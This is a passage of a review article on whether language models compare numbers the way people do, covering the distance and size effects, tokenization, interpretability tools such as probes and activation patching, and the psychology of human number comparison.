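# Whether neural networks compare quantities the way human number cognition does

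## The question and the terms it needs

Number comparison, the task of judging which of two quantities is larger, is one of the standard experiments in the psychology of number. Adults are almost always right when comparing 8 with 9 or 2 with 9, but they answer sooner for 2 and 9. Psychologists call this the distance effect, and many of them explain it with a mental number line. In this account, people place both numbers on an internal ordered scale and compare their positions, and neighbouring positions are easy to confuse.

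A language model, a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, can be given the same test. After the words "The maximum of 8 and 9 is", and after the same sentence with 2 and 9, even small models nearly always continue with 9. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether a model treats the two pairs differently. If it does, it might give 9 a slightly lower probability in the first sentence than in the second. Its internal representations of 8 and 9 might be more alike than those of 2 and 9. If it writes out its reasoning before it answers, it might write more about the close pair.

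### Three senses of "human-like"

Researchers who call a network's handling of numbers human-like may mean one of three things. They may mean that the network has difficulty with the same pairs of numbers that people do. They may mean that its internal states place numbers at the relative distances psychologists propose for people, usually with logarithmic compression, so that 1 and 10 are as far apart as 10 and 100. Or they may mean that it uses the same procedure as people, for instance finding both numbers on one scale and checking which lies further along, rather than comparing digits from the left. Procedure here corresponds to what the vision scientist David Marr called the algorithmic level, which covers the variables a system uses and the steps it applies to them, whether the hardware is a brain or a chip.

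In people, psychologists mostly infer the arrangement of numbers from the difficulty of comparing them. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) sets out the usual reasoning that the distance, size and ratio effects together imply a logarithmically compressed number line. Researchers can check the arrangement more directly in networks, because they can read out every internal state. This check is useful because one of the three properties can occur without the others.

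A program could store the logarithm of every number it receives, yet ignore those values and decide each comparison by going through the digits from the left. Its stored values would have the human arrangement, but comparing 8 with 9 would take exactly as long as comparing 2 with 9. An extra line of code that made the program pause longer when the numbers were close would give it the human pattern of difficulty as well. It would still be comparing digits, which is nothing like reading positions off a scale.

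Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, found a logarithmic arrangement of numbers in both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, then tested each model on which of two expressions stood for more, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy depended on the ratio of the two quantities, with a Weber fraction of about 0.20, meaning the quantities had to differ by roughly 20 percent for Llama to tell them apart at the set accuracy. Published human values run from 0.10 to 0.25, although the uncertainty around Llama's figure (0.04 to 0.36) is wider than that whole range. Mistral's accuracy followed the difference between the quantities better than their ratio, and its Weber fraction was 0.53. So the two models had different patterns of difficulty despite having the same kind of arrangement. Cacioli also altered the models' internal states, and in Llama this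 hardly changed the answer at the layer where the logarithmic arrangement was clearest. This is weak evidence that the arrangement at that layer plays no part in how Llama compares quantities, because Cacioli changed the states along only one straight direction per layer, and a model could use them in some other way.

The difficulty a model has with a comparison is also weak evidence of the procedure it uses. In *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), a model's accuracy on pairs of three-digit numbers fell from 0.97 when one number was half the other to 0.68 when they differed by a fifteenth. Comparing the numbers on an internal scale would produce that decline, but so would a procedure that read only the first digit reliably, because close numbers can share a first digit, as 448 and 480 do, while a three-digit number and its half never do.

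The human procedure is not settled either, so anyone who claims that a model uses it has to specify which procedure they mean. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) recounts that Poltrock and Schwartz proposed in 1984 that people compare two-digit numbers digit by digit, and that in 1990 Dehaene, Dupoux and Mehler documented signs of both whole-number and digit-level processing.

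### How a number enters a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design that processes text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a piece of text that the model reads as one unit, and models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) reports that Llama 3, Pythia and OLMo 2 read 578 as a single token, while Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 read it as the three tokens 5, 7 and 8. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that the newer Llama models and the open GPT models have a separate token for every number of one to three digits, and split longer numbers into chunks.

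With whole-number tokens, 578 and 579 are separate entries in the model's vocabulary. Nothing in the entries shows that the numbers are consecutive or that they share two digits, so the model has to learn both facts from its training text. If each digit is its own token, the model receives the digits directly but still has to work out the number's value from them.

The model turns each token into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers (a vector), and revises it layer by layer. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers and hidden states of 3,584 numbers. Each layer has two parts. Its 28 attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Its feed-forward layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one token's hidden state at a time through 18,944 units called neurons, each of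 which responds to some combinations of values in the hidden state and barely to others. Both parts add their results to the hidden state rather than replacing it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it yields one token.

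Qwen receives each digit in "The maximum of 60 and 10 is" as a separate token. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the hidden state at the 6 cannot reflect the 0 that follows, and the number 60 is first available as a whole at its second digit. The model can first compare the two numbers at the last digit of 10, once an attention head has brought information about 60 there. It then has to write its answer, starting with a 6 or a 1.

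How a model writes numbers matters at least as much as how it reads them. Baeumel and her co-authors trained small four-layer transformers on three-digit addition, varying the input and output formats separately. Learning speed, accuracy and hidden states all followed the output format. All the models wrote the units digit first. At the equals sign, only the units digit of the sum could be read from the hidden states of models that wrote digit by digit, while all three digits could be read by the last layer in models that wrote whole numbers. It isn't known whether this result carries over to comparison in large models, but it suggests caution when a study compares Llama with Qwen, because the two may have learned somewhat different tasks. Of 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning that Baeumel and colleagues surveyed, about 10 percent reported how the models split numbers, and 69 percent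 compared models across formats without reporting this.

### Tools for looking inside

The simplest tool is a similarity measure. If the hidden states for 8 and 9 are the vectors *a* and *b*, the cosine of the angle between them is *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|). It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A researcher can then check whether the cosine is higher for 8 and 9 than for 2 and 9.

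Representational similarity analysis extends this to a whole set of numbers. The researcher measures the distance between the hidden states for each pair of numbers, calculates the distances a theory predicts, and correlates the rank order of the two lists. A linear scale puts 1 and 2 as far apart as 8 and 9, while a logarithmic scale puts 1 and 2 nearly six times as far apart as 8 and 9 (log 2 − log 1 = 0.69 and log 9 − log 8 = 0.12, using natural logarithms). Cacioli used 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000, which make 325 pairs. As Cacioli acknowledges, the method cannot show that the scale is specifically logarithmic, because any smooth compression of large numbers would give similar correlations.

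A probe is a simple predictor, often just a weighted sum, that researchers train to read a quantity, such as a number's size, from hidden states. If it succeeds on numbers outside its training set, the hidden states contain the information in an accessible form. Success on the training numbers alone can be uninformative. Cacioli's probe had 4,096 input values and only 26 numbers to fit, so it fitted them perfectly at every layer and could not show which layers represented size best.

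All of these tools show what information is present in a model, but not whether the model uses it, because information can sit in a hidden state without affecting the answer. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to intervene, usually by activation patching. Hindupur and colleagues run Qwen on the pair (60, 10) and save part of its internal state. They then run it on (3, 10), where the correct answer is 10, and overwrite the matching part of the state with the saved one. If the answer changes, that part of the state influences the comparison. The model switches to 3 rather than 60, so the patch has carried over the information that the first number is larger, but not the number itself. Researchers can also patch a single direction within the hidden state and compare the effect with that of patching random directions, to rule out that any disturbance would have done the same.

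Patching can show that a component is sufficient to change a model's answer, but not that it is necessary, because the model might reach the same answer by another route if the component were removed. Patching also works only when the model's answers have room to change. In Cacioli's planned test, which used ordinary numerals, the models were nearly always right, so the patches had almost no room to shift their answers. The informative runs therefore used expressions like "three dozen".

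### What stands in for reaction time

When people compare numbers, difficulty shows mainly in how long they take. Most language models, as Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, use a fixed amount of computation for every token. Comparing 8 with 9 therefore takes the same layers as comparing 2 with 9, and response time mostly reflects the hardware. Two exceptions are CALM, which stops early once the model is confident enough, and Mixture-of-Depths, which chooses which layers to run for each token.

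Every study needs a linking hypothesis, an assumption that connects something measurable in the model to human reaction time. In *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023) assumed that the more similar two numbers' hidden states are, the longer a comparison would take. This method works on models that cannot follow instructions, but the model never actually compares the numbers. Shah and Varma's 2025 review, *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models*, warns against such "distal" links, where the measure taken from the model is far removed from the one taken from people. The 2023 paper says it is not suggesting that models process numbers as people do.

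The model's confidence is a second candidate for comparison with human response times. Researchers take the probability *p* that the model gives a token, compute its surprisal, −log *p*, and assume that higher surprisal means slower human responses. Surprisal has had some success in predicting reading times, but it underestimates how much people slow down at sentences that invite a wrong first interpretation, and its values change with the wording of the prompt.

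Error rate needs the least interpretation, because the model performs the same task as people. But errors can have causes unrelated to number. Mistral scored 50 percent on one set of questions about plain numerals, with the options labelled A and B, because its choice depended on the position of the options. Cacioli interprets this as an inability to use magnitude for comparison. But the same model scored 99.4 percent on the numeral prompts prepared for patching, so the answer format is the more likely cause.

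For models that reason in writing before they answer, the length of that reasoning can also be compared with human response times. Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT measured length in tokens because, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains, processing time depends more on the hardware than on the effort a problem takes. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that the MIT group tested seven kinds of task and found that DeepSeek-R1's token counts correlated with human response times at 0.57 on average within a task and at 0.97 between tasks. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) replied, in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, that such a correlation does not establish a shared cause. Another critic, Dujmović, argued that two systems can find the same problems hard without solving them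 in the same way. Hu and Wang defend the match in difficulty. In their own tests, harder arithmetic drew longer reasoning in 47 of 48 comparisons, which is hard to explain by general wordiness but does not answer Dujmović's objection. The measure also cannot be used when a model answers straight away.

A newer proposal treats the layer at which a model's answer settles as something like response time. The number of layers is constant, but the layer at which the answer settles can vary. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) converted the hidden state at every layer into a provisional prediction and recorded the layer from which the correct answer stayed ahead. Across 20 models, adding measures of this kind predicted human accuracy, response time and similar data better than the final output alone. The tasks included recalling capital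 cities and judging syllogisms, but none was number comparison. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) reports a similar link for reading. People are slower on words that a model resolves in later layers, even when the words are equally surprising. Its data cannot yet show whether the extra computation itself slows readers. The equivalent test for numbers would be whether a model settles on 9 as larger than 8 at a later layer than it settles on 9 as larger than 2.

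## How people compare numbers

Psychologists have reproduced the distance effect many times since 1967, but they still disagree about its cause, which may differ between arrays of dots and written digits. The cause is more disputed for written digits, which are also the closer comparison for language models because these models read written numbers.

### The distance and size effects

Moyer and Landauer (1967), in *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, asked how an educated adult decides which of two digits is larger. People might judge digits as they judge lengths or weights, look up a stored answer for each pair, or count the gap between the two values. Participants pressed the button on the side of the larger digit, according to *Empirical and Theoretical Studies on Number Comparison*. They responded faster when the digits were further apart. Stored answers don't easily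 explain this pattern, and if people counted the gap, they would respond more slowly to digits further apart, because a larger gap takes longer to count.

The response times fitted an equation that A. T. Welford had proposed in 1960 for judgements of physical magnitude. If *L* is the larger number and *S* the smaller, the time grows with

log( *L* / (*L* − *S*) )

With natural logarithms, this comes to 2.20 for 8 and 9, 0.25 for 2 and 9, and 0.69 for 1 and 2. The equation therefore predicts both the distance effect and the size effect (8 and 9 are harder to compare than 1 and 2). It depends only on the ratio of the two numbers, so under this equation both effects are consequences of a single ratio effect.

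Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova (2016), in *The Source of the Symbolic Numerical Distance and Size Effects*, had 18 students compare all pairs of digits from 1 to 9. Each extra unit of distance between the digits shortened response time by about 20 milliseconds, and each extra unit in their sum lengthened it by about 7 milliseconds. The students made errors on 2.5 percent of trials. In *The Cognitive Mechanisms of the SNARC Effect*, 35 people compared single digits with 5. Their responses sped up by about 15 milliseconds per unit of distance from 5, and every participant showed the effect.

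In 1971 J. M. Parkman proposed an explanation that needed no internal scale. Parkman had found that response time rose linearly with the smaller of the two digits, and suggested that people count up internally until they reach one of the digits, which must be the smaller, and then choose the other. Counting would also produce much of the distance effect, because digits that are far apart include a small one. The smaller digit averages 4.5 among pairs that differ by one, and is 1 in the only pair that differs by eight, 1 and 9.

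Moyer and Landauer (1973), in *Determinants of reaction time for digit inequality judgments*, reanalysed Parkman's data and found them consistent with Welford's equation. The 2016 measurements are also evidence against the counter model. Comparing 2 with 4 instead of 2 with 3 adds one unit of distance, which shortens the response by about 20 milliseconds, and one unit to the sum, which lengthens it by about 7. People should therefore respond about 13 milliseconds faster, whereas they would be no faster if only the smaller digit mattered.

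### Dots, digits and Weber's law

People make far more errors comparing dots than comparing digits. In the first experiment in *Dissociation of Size and Distance Effect in Numerical Magnitude Comparison* (Garsmeur, Morand and Knops, 2026), 33 adults compared written numbers between 11 and 99 with 55, and arrays of 11 to 99 dots with an array of 55. They were right 95 percent of the time with written numbers and 63 percent with dots, and they took longer with dots (777 milliseconds against 562).

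People's accuracy in comparing groups of dots roughly follows Weber's law, which holds that the smallest difference people can detect is a constant fraction of the quantity. Someone who can just tell 12 dots from 10 should just be able to tell about 120 from 100. Most psychologists attribute this to an approximate number system, which would also explain how infants, animals and adults without number words can compare quantities. In the classic account, people translate written digits into the same kind of approximate value before comparing them. Psychologists call this account analogue because in it people represent numbers as continuous magnitudes rather than as separate symbols.

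Two models of the internal scale both produce Weber's law. In the logarithmic model, a number *a* lands at ln *a* on the scale, plus random noise. The noise has a standard deviation of *w*, the Weber fraction, whatever the number. A person comparing *a* with *b* picks whichever has the higher noisy value. Because both values are noisy, their difference has a standard deviation of √2·*w*, and the chance of a correct answer is

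P(correct) = Φ( |ln(*a*/*b*)| / (√2·*w*) )

Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal bell curve that lies below the point *z* standard deviations above its mean. It is 0.5, the accuracy expected from guessing, when the two numbers are equal, and it approaches 1 as they move apart.

The linear model spaces numbers evenly but makes larger ones noisier, so *a* has a standard deviation of *w·a*. The noise in the difference is then *w*·√(*a*² + *b*²), which gives

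P(correct) = Φ( |*a* − *b*| / (*w*·√(*a*² + *b*²)) )

For 8 against 9 with *w* = 0.2, the logarithmic model gives 0.118 / 0.283 = 0.416, and the linear model gives 1 / (0.2 × 12.04) = 0.415. Φ converts both to about 66 percent correct. Doubling both numbers changes neither result, as Weber's law requires. At this value of *w*, the two models' predictions differ by less than one percentage point for every pair of numbers, so accuracy alone hardly distinguishes them.

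Both formulas predict that people do better than chance however small the difference between two numbers. With *w* = 0.2, both predict about 51 percent correct when people compare 100 with 101. Scientific American's *Humans Can Spot Tiny Numerical Differences* describes a study whose data fitted a model of this kind better than one with an absolute limit below which people can only guess.

Pairs too close to tell apart, such as 54 and 55, can't fully explain why participants in Garsmeur and colleagues' first experiment scored only 63 percent on dots, although the paper gives that explanation. With *w* = 0.2, the linear formula predicts about 85 percent correct over the full set of numbers they used. In their second experiment, which used between 5 and 45 dots in steps of five, participants scored 96 percent. Part of the difference may come from the displays, since in some arrays of the first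 experiment the total area of the dots, or the outline around them, pointed to the wrong answer. Human Weber fractions come mostly from dot tasks like these and vary with the display, so falling within the human range is a fairly loose standard for a language model.

The analogue account has more trouble explaining how people compare written digits. Krajcsi and colleagues calculated that a Weber fraction of 0.11 would produce their students' overall error rate of 2.5 percent. But with that fraction, both formulas predict only about 78 percent accuracy when comparing 8 with 9, while the error slopes the group measured imply about 92 percent.

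Defenders of the analogue account can answer that people may add up repeated noisy readings of the difference until the total passes a threshold, rather than rely on one reading. Close numbers then need more readings, so the person takes longer but still usually gets the answer right. Such models describe many quick decisions well, but they also predict that evidence builds up very slowly when two numbers are nearly indistinguishable. Krajcsi and colleagues estimated how fast evidence builds up from their students' response times and errors, and found a rate well above zero even for pairs like 8 and 9. They warn that their estimation method may be unreliable and that researchers can define the difficulty of a pair in other ways.

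### Is the internal scale compressed?

Accuracy can't separate the two models, so researchers have looked for more direct evidence of the scale. In 2003 Andreas Nieder and Earl Miller published an analysis of neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had learned to match small numbers of dots. Each neuron fired most for one number and less for neighbouring numbers. On a linear axis, the responses fell away more gradually towards larger numbers than towards smaller ones, and neurons that preferred larger numbers responded to a wider range. On a logarithmic axis, the curves were close to symmetrical and about equally wide, as the logarithmic model with constant noise predicts.

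The recordings are good evidence of compression but weaker evidence of a logarithm, because a power function such as the cube root accounts for the shape of the curves almost as well. Because they come from monkeys looking at a few dots, they don't show that people use such neurons to compare written numerals such as 8 and 9. They also don't show how the monkeys' brains use these responses to reach a decision.

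Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues (2008) tested the Mundurukú, an Amazonian people whose language has few number words. Participants saw a line with one dot at the left end and ten at the right, and pointed to where other numbers belonged. The midpoint of this line is 5.5 on a linear scale and about 3.2 on a logarithmic scale. The Mundurukú spaced the numbers roughly logarithmically, whether they came as dots, tones or Mundurukú words. American adults spaced small or symbolic numbers evenly, but compressed the scale for quantities they could not easily count. Dehaene and colleagues concluded that the logarithmic scale is intuitive and that people learn the linear scale through education.

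There are at least two other explanations for the curve, however. People with a linear internal scale might judge each number by its ratio to the two ends. They would then also put about 3.2 in the middle of a line from 1 to 10, because the ratio of 3.2 to 1 is about the same as the ratio of 10 to 3.2. Alternatively, Cicchini, Anobile and Burr (2014), discussed in *Different sources of the numerical comparison size effect* (Krajcsi and Kojouharova, 2026), argued that people blend the number in front of them with the ones they have just seen. If people's sense of larger numbers is noisier, they would rely more on recent numbers when placing them. This would pull large numbers further towards the middle, so placements would look compressed even if the internal scale were linear. A compressed scale would make sense under efficient coding, the theory that a limited system gives finer resolution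 to the values it encounters more often, but placement on a line is not strong evidence that people have one.

Written numbers fit Weber's law less neatly than dots do. When people compare quantities with 55, those below it should be easier on average than those above, because 45 differs from 55 by a larger ratio than 65 does. With dots, Garsmeur and colleagues found response times of 743 milliseconds for arrays below 55 and 815 milliseconds for those above. With written numbers the order reversed, with 568 milliseconds below and 556 above. But in both formats, response times changed more steeply with distance below 55 than above it, as expected from a compressed scale.

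### Numbers with more than one digit

If people compare two-digit numbers digit by digit from the left, rather than by overall size, they should compare 71 with 55 as quickly as 79 with 55, because the tens digits are enough to tell which number is larger in both pairs.

Dehaene, Dupoux and Mehler (1990), in *Is Numerical Comparison Digital?*, had 35 French volunteers judge whether numbers from 11 to 99 were larger or smaller than 55. Errors rose from 0.2 percent at the ends of the range to 6.8 percent in the fifties. Response times closely followed the logarithm of the distance from 55 (a correlation of 0.91). Outside the fifties, where the tens digit alone is enough to decide, the units digit still affected response times, but no more than its contribution to the distance would predict. This favours the view that people compare two-digit numbers as whole quantities rather than digit by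 digit.

But response times also jumped at a decade boundary. Participants were 84 milliseconds slower for 50 than for 49, while neighbouring steps averaged 13 milliseconds. A smooth internal scale has no decade boundaries, so the digits themselves must have affected the response. According to the abstract, similar jumps occurred when the comparison number was 66, but not when it was 65. One possible explanation was that people compare tens and units at the same time and the results interfere. Dehaene and colleagues tested this by showing the units digit before the tens digit, which should have changed the units digit's influence, but it did not. They took this as support for the whole-number account.

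Stronger evidence that people process digits separately came in 2001, when Hans-Christoph Nuerk, Ulrich Weger and Klaus Willmes reported the unit–decade compatibility effect. People compare 42 with 57 faster and more accurately than 47 with 62, although both pairs are 15 apart. The larger number in the first pair, 57, has both the larger tens digit and the larger units digit, whereas 62 has the larger tens digit but the smaller units digit. According to *Attention allows the SNARC effect to operate on multiple number lines*, the researchers matched the two kinds of pair for both distance and logarithmic distance, so neither a linear nor a logarithmic scale of whole numbers accounts for the difference. *On the perceptual generality of the unit decade compatibility effect* (Nuerk, Weger and Willmes, 2004) describes the effect as inconsistent with a single number line for whole numbers.

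The compatibility effect has replicated well. *Two-Digit Number Processing Is Decomposed and Not Analog*, a 2026 conference abstract by Sumalvico and Nuerk, combined 63 studies and found a large average effect (η² = 0.37, meaning that compatibility accounts for roughly 37% of the variation), though its size varied considerably with the design and the participants. *Age-related effects in magnitude and place-value processing* found both distance and compatibility effects in every range of numbers it tested, including four-digit numbers.

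Whether people compare digit by digit seems to depend on how an experimenter presents the numbers. In their second experiment, Garsmeur and colleagues showed two decimals side by side, such as 0.48 and 0.56, or 0.49 and 0.51. When the first decimal digits differed, the usual distance effect reversed, and people were slower for decimals that were further apart. The researchers attribute this to the last digits, which in their set differed most when the decimals were closest (9 and 1 in the second pair, 8 and 6 in the first). In a third experiment, participants saw one decimal at a time and compared it with 0.55, and the usual distance effect returned. This suggests that people rely more on overall size when they hold a fixed standard in memory.

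The earlier research that Dehaene and colleagues review gives clearer evidence of digit-by-digit comparison for longer numbers. When people compare numbers of three to six digits, their response times depend mainly on whether the numbers are the same length and on where the digits first differ, reading from the left.

Spoken language can also affect how people compare written numbers. French speakers say 72 as "sixty-twelve" and 85 as "four-twenty-five". Both digits of 85 are larger than the corresponding digits of 72, but in the spoken words, 60 is less than 80 while 12 is more than 5. In *When Numbers Whisper Their Names*, Janssen, Knops and colleagues (2026) tested 60 French speakers and found compatibility effects for both the digits and the parts of the words. Dehaene and colleagues had inferred that the representation is largely independent of language because their French results closely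 matched earlier English ones. The newer result suggests that this conclusion was too strong.

Processing digits separately therefore does not by itself make a language model different from people. A more informative test would be whether comparing 47 with 62 is harder for the model than comparing 42 with 57, and whether this changes when one of the numbers is a fixed standard.

### The dispute over written digits

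The distance effect can arise without an internal scale of magnitudes. In 1976 William Banks and colleagues proposed that people first label each digit "large" or "small". If the labels differ, as they usually would for 2 and 9, people can answer at once. If both digits get the same label, as 8 and 9 usually would, people need extra time. The boundary between large and small shifts randomly from trial to trial, so the closer two digits are, the more often they share a label.

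Krajcsi and colleagues have developed a broader alternative, the discrete semantic system. In this account, people store written numbers as they store words, in a network of linked items, while the approximate number system still handles dots. The account also gives the distance and size effects separate causes. The size effect arises because people meet small numbers more often and so process them faster. The distance effect may come from associations with the answers "larger" and "smaller". If every pair of digits from 1 to 9 is equally common, 9 is the larger number in all of its pairs, 8 in 87.5 percent and 2 in 12.5 percent, so the associations of 9 are very similar to those of 8 and very different from those of 2.

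Experiments with ordinary digits can't easily distinguish the two accounts, because both predict almost the same pattern. In the 2016 experiment, Welford's equation accounted for 88 percent of the variation in average response times between pairs, and the best version of the semantic model accounted for 89 percent. The group therefore taught people unfamiliar symbols for the numbers 1 to 9 and controlled how often each appeared. When all the symbols were equally common, participants showed a distance effect but no detectable size effect. When small numbers were more common, as in everyday life, they showed both effects. The analogue account predicts a size effect in both conditions.

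This is the group's most direct evidence, but the samples were small (14 and 13 people). The approximate number system could respond to the new symbols only if people connected them with quantities. The researchers checked this by testing whether a new symbol sped up the response to an ordinary digit of similar value. It tended to, but the effect was not statistically significant in either sample, so participants might have learned the symbols partly as an ordered list, like letters of the alphabet.

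The group also tested the distance effect by leaving out the middle of the range. When only 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9 are used, 3 and 7 are four units apart in value but next to each other in order, so their associations with "larger" are similar. Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2017), in *Symbolic Numerical Distance Effect Does Not Reflect the Difference between Numbers*, did this with written symbols. According to their 2026 paper, the distance effect followed the associations in that experiment and in a later one with ordinary digits. In the same paper, they repeated the test with dots, multiplying each value by five. For dots, distance in value explained 62 percent of the variation in average response times, and distance in order explained 44 percent. Dots and written numbers thus gave opposite results on much the same test. However, people who see the same few symbols hundreds of times may learn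 which button goes with which symbol, which could hide an internal scale that they use elsewhere.

If the distance and size effects both come from a single ratio effect, people with a large distance effect should also have a large size effect. Krajcsi found this with dots but not with digits, as the Psychonomic Society's *More than a line* explains. Garsmeur and colleagues tried two-digit numbers and decimals to see whether the digits 1 to 9 were too familiar. The table gives the correlations they found between the two effects. Negative values mean that the effects grow together, because response times fall with distance and rise with size.

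| Experiment | Dots | Written numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1: compared with 55 | −0.65 | −0.01 (two-digit numbers) |
| 2: two numbers at once | −0.81 | −0.19 (single digits) |
| 3: compared with 0.55 for decimals, 55 for dots | −0.32 | 0.14 (decimals) |

The ranges of uncertainty for dots and decimals overlap in the third experiment, so that experiment adds little evidence. The second experiment also produced a correlation of 0.40 for decimals, but the researchers attribute this to people comparing the digits separately.

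The same study contains some evidence for the analogue account. Only 25 of the 44 people in the second experiment had a reliable size effect with single digits. Among those 25, the two effects were strongly correlated (−0.71), almost as strongly as with dots. Garsmeur and colleagues suggest that some people may use the approximate number system for digits while most do not. In the same experiment, people with a strong ratio effect for dots also tended to have one for digits (a correlation of 0.56), although the first experiment showed no such link. A shared system could produce that correlation, but so could general differences in speed. Other work suggests that distance effects may not all have the same source. Krajcsi and Szűcs (2022), in *Symbolic number comparison and number priming*, found no strong correlation between the distance effect in comparison and the tendency to process a number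 more easily after a nearby one.

How often people see a quantity also affects how they compare dots, which neither side had expected. In the second study of their 2026 paper, Krajcsi and Kojouharova varied how often 61 participants saw each quantity. The size effect in response times was largest when small quantities were common and smallest when large ones were. Frequency did not change the size effect in errors or the distance effect, and its influence faded during the session, so the researchers attribute it to an additional process rather than to the approximate number system. Still, the result means that a size effect alone is poor evidence for an internal scale, even with dots.

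A different objection concerns the shapes of the digits. Dale Cohen (2009) had people decide whether a digit was a 5 and argued that their response times depended on how much it looked like a 5, rather than on how close it was in value. *Single-digit Arabic numbers do not automatically activate magnitude representations* describes Cohen's measure of similarity as the number of lines two digits share divided by the number they do not. On a calculator display, 5 differs from both 6 and 9 by a single line, although 9 is four times as far away in value. This is a serious problem for studies in which people only have to recognise a digit, but less so for comparison, where they need to know which number is larger. *Further insights into the operation of the Chinese number system* describes a later experiment by Cohen and colleagues in which people made larger-or-smaller judgements. Numerical distance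 strongly predicted performance, but physical similarity also contributed.

The evidence now favours the view that people use different processes to compare dots and written numbers, at least in most people, though much of it comes from one research group and from small samples. The associative account is especially relevant to language models because they learn from text, which contains information about how often numbers occur and what they occur with. Krajcsi and Kojouharova cite studies in which these regularities resemble human performance on number comparison, but they caution that this does not show that people rely on them, because an analogue scale would predict nearly the same performance.

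## Which numbers models treat as similar

To test whether models treat close numbers as more alike than distant ones, researchers have compared hidden states and asked models directly how similar two numbers are.

### Single digits in small models

Later studies followed the approach that Shah and colleagues took in their 2023 paper, *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*. They tested six models (T5, BART, RoBERTa, XLNet, BERT and GPT-2) that were small even then, with 110 to 140 million parameters each, the values a network learns in training. They fed in the numbers 1 to 9 as digits and as words, and computed the cosine between the hidden states of every pair at each layer. They hypothesized that the mental number line is implicit in the statistics of language, so a network could learn it from text without any circuitry built for numbers.

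R², the share of the variation that a fitted line or curve accounts for, averaged 0.95 for the distance effect, 0.65 for the size effect and 0.79 for the ratio effect. The size effect was strong only for digits, at 0.84, and stayed below 0.60 for number words.

These figures make the fit look tighter than it was. The numbers 1 to 9 form 36 pairs, but Shah and colleagues averaged the similarities of all pairs with the same distance before fitting the line, which left eight points. This removed any scatter among pairs with the same distance, such as the eight pairs that are one apart. If distance explained only half of the variation among the 36 pairs and the rest was random, a line through the eight averages would typically have an R² of about 0.85. If distance explained four fifths, the R² would be about 0.96. The researchers also rescaled the similarities to run from 0 to 1, so a drop in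 cosine from 0.99 to 0.98 would look the same as a drop from 0.9 to 0.3.

The size effect has a more basic problem: Shah and colleagues grouped the pairs by their smaller number and do not mention holding distance constant. Pairs whose smaller number is 1 are 4.5 apart on average, and this average falls by half a unit per step, reaching 1 for the only pair whose smaller number is 8. A model with evenly spaced numbers, whose similarities fell linearly with distance, would therefore get a perfect R² for size without having any size effect. The R² of 0.84 for digits is thus poor evidence of compression. The ratio fit preserves more of the variation among pairs and is probably the most informative of the three.

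The same researchers also placed each model's nine numbers on a line so that the gaps between them matched the differences between hidden states as closely as possible. The positions' correlation with the logarithms of 1 to 9 averaged 0.56, and was 0.83 for GPT-2 with digits. Evenly spaced positions would have had a correlation of about 0.95, so most models were not close to either a logarithmic or a linear scale. The numbers 2 and 9 were furthest out of place, and Shah and colleagues suggest the special role of 9 in bargain prices as a possible reason. Versions of the models with about three times as many parameters were no closer to the human pattern.

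The distance fit also depends on the layer, falling from 0.96 in the first to 0.91 in the last. *Do Large Language Models Perceive Orderly Number Concepts as Humans?* reports that number representations similarly become less orderly in later layers, and in Llama 3.1 links this to how the model uses context and prepares the next token.

*The Representational Geometry of Number* repeated the three tests on BERT, GPT-2 and two newer models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math, with the numbers inside sentences such as "I have a total of 3 apples." The distance and ratio effects were again nearly perfect. In Qwen2.5-Math, the size effect appeared in sentences about a bigger number or the next number, but not in sentences about a lower number or the previous one. This study also compared similarity with the smaller number of each pair. Distance alone should produce a size effect in that calculation, so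 finding one is weaker evidence than not finding one. The missing effect suggests that in some sentences the larger numbers were, if anything, more spread out than the small ones, which is the opposite of compression.

A distance effect in a model, as in people, could arise without a scale of magnitudes. Neighbouring numbers occur in similar contexts ("two or three days"), which could make their hidden states similar even if the model has not learned how large the numbers are.

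### Value and spelling in longer numbers

Tests with single digits cannot show whether spelling matters, because any two different digits have an edit distance of 1. Longer numbers can be close in spelling but far apart in value, or the reverse. For example, 100 and 200 differ in only one character, while 199 and 200 differ in all three.

Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral-8x22B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each model answered about a million questions, because the researchers presented the pairs in both orders. They then tried to explain the ratings with edit distance and with a measure of numerical distance that they call Log-Linear:

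d(*x*, *y*) = 1 − exp( −|log(*x* + ε) − log(*y* + ε)| )

The constant ε is 0.0001 and is there only because zero has no logarithm. For positive whole numbers it makes almost no difference. Without it, the term between the bars is the logarithm of the larger number divided by the smaller, and taking the exponential of its negative gives the smaller divided by the larger. The formula therefore reduces to

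d = 1 − smaller / larger

The difference between two numbers divided by the larger one is 0.11 for 8 and 9, 0.50 for 1 and 2, and 0.78 for 2 and 9. It is also 0.11 for 80 and 90, because it depends only on the ratio of the two numbers. If a model's ratings follow this measure, they show the distance, size and ratio effects together.

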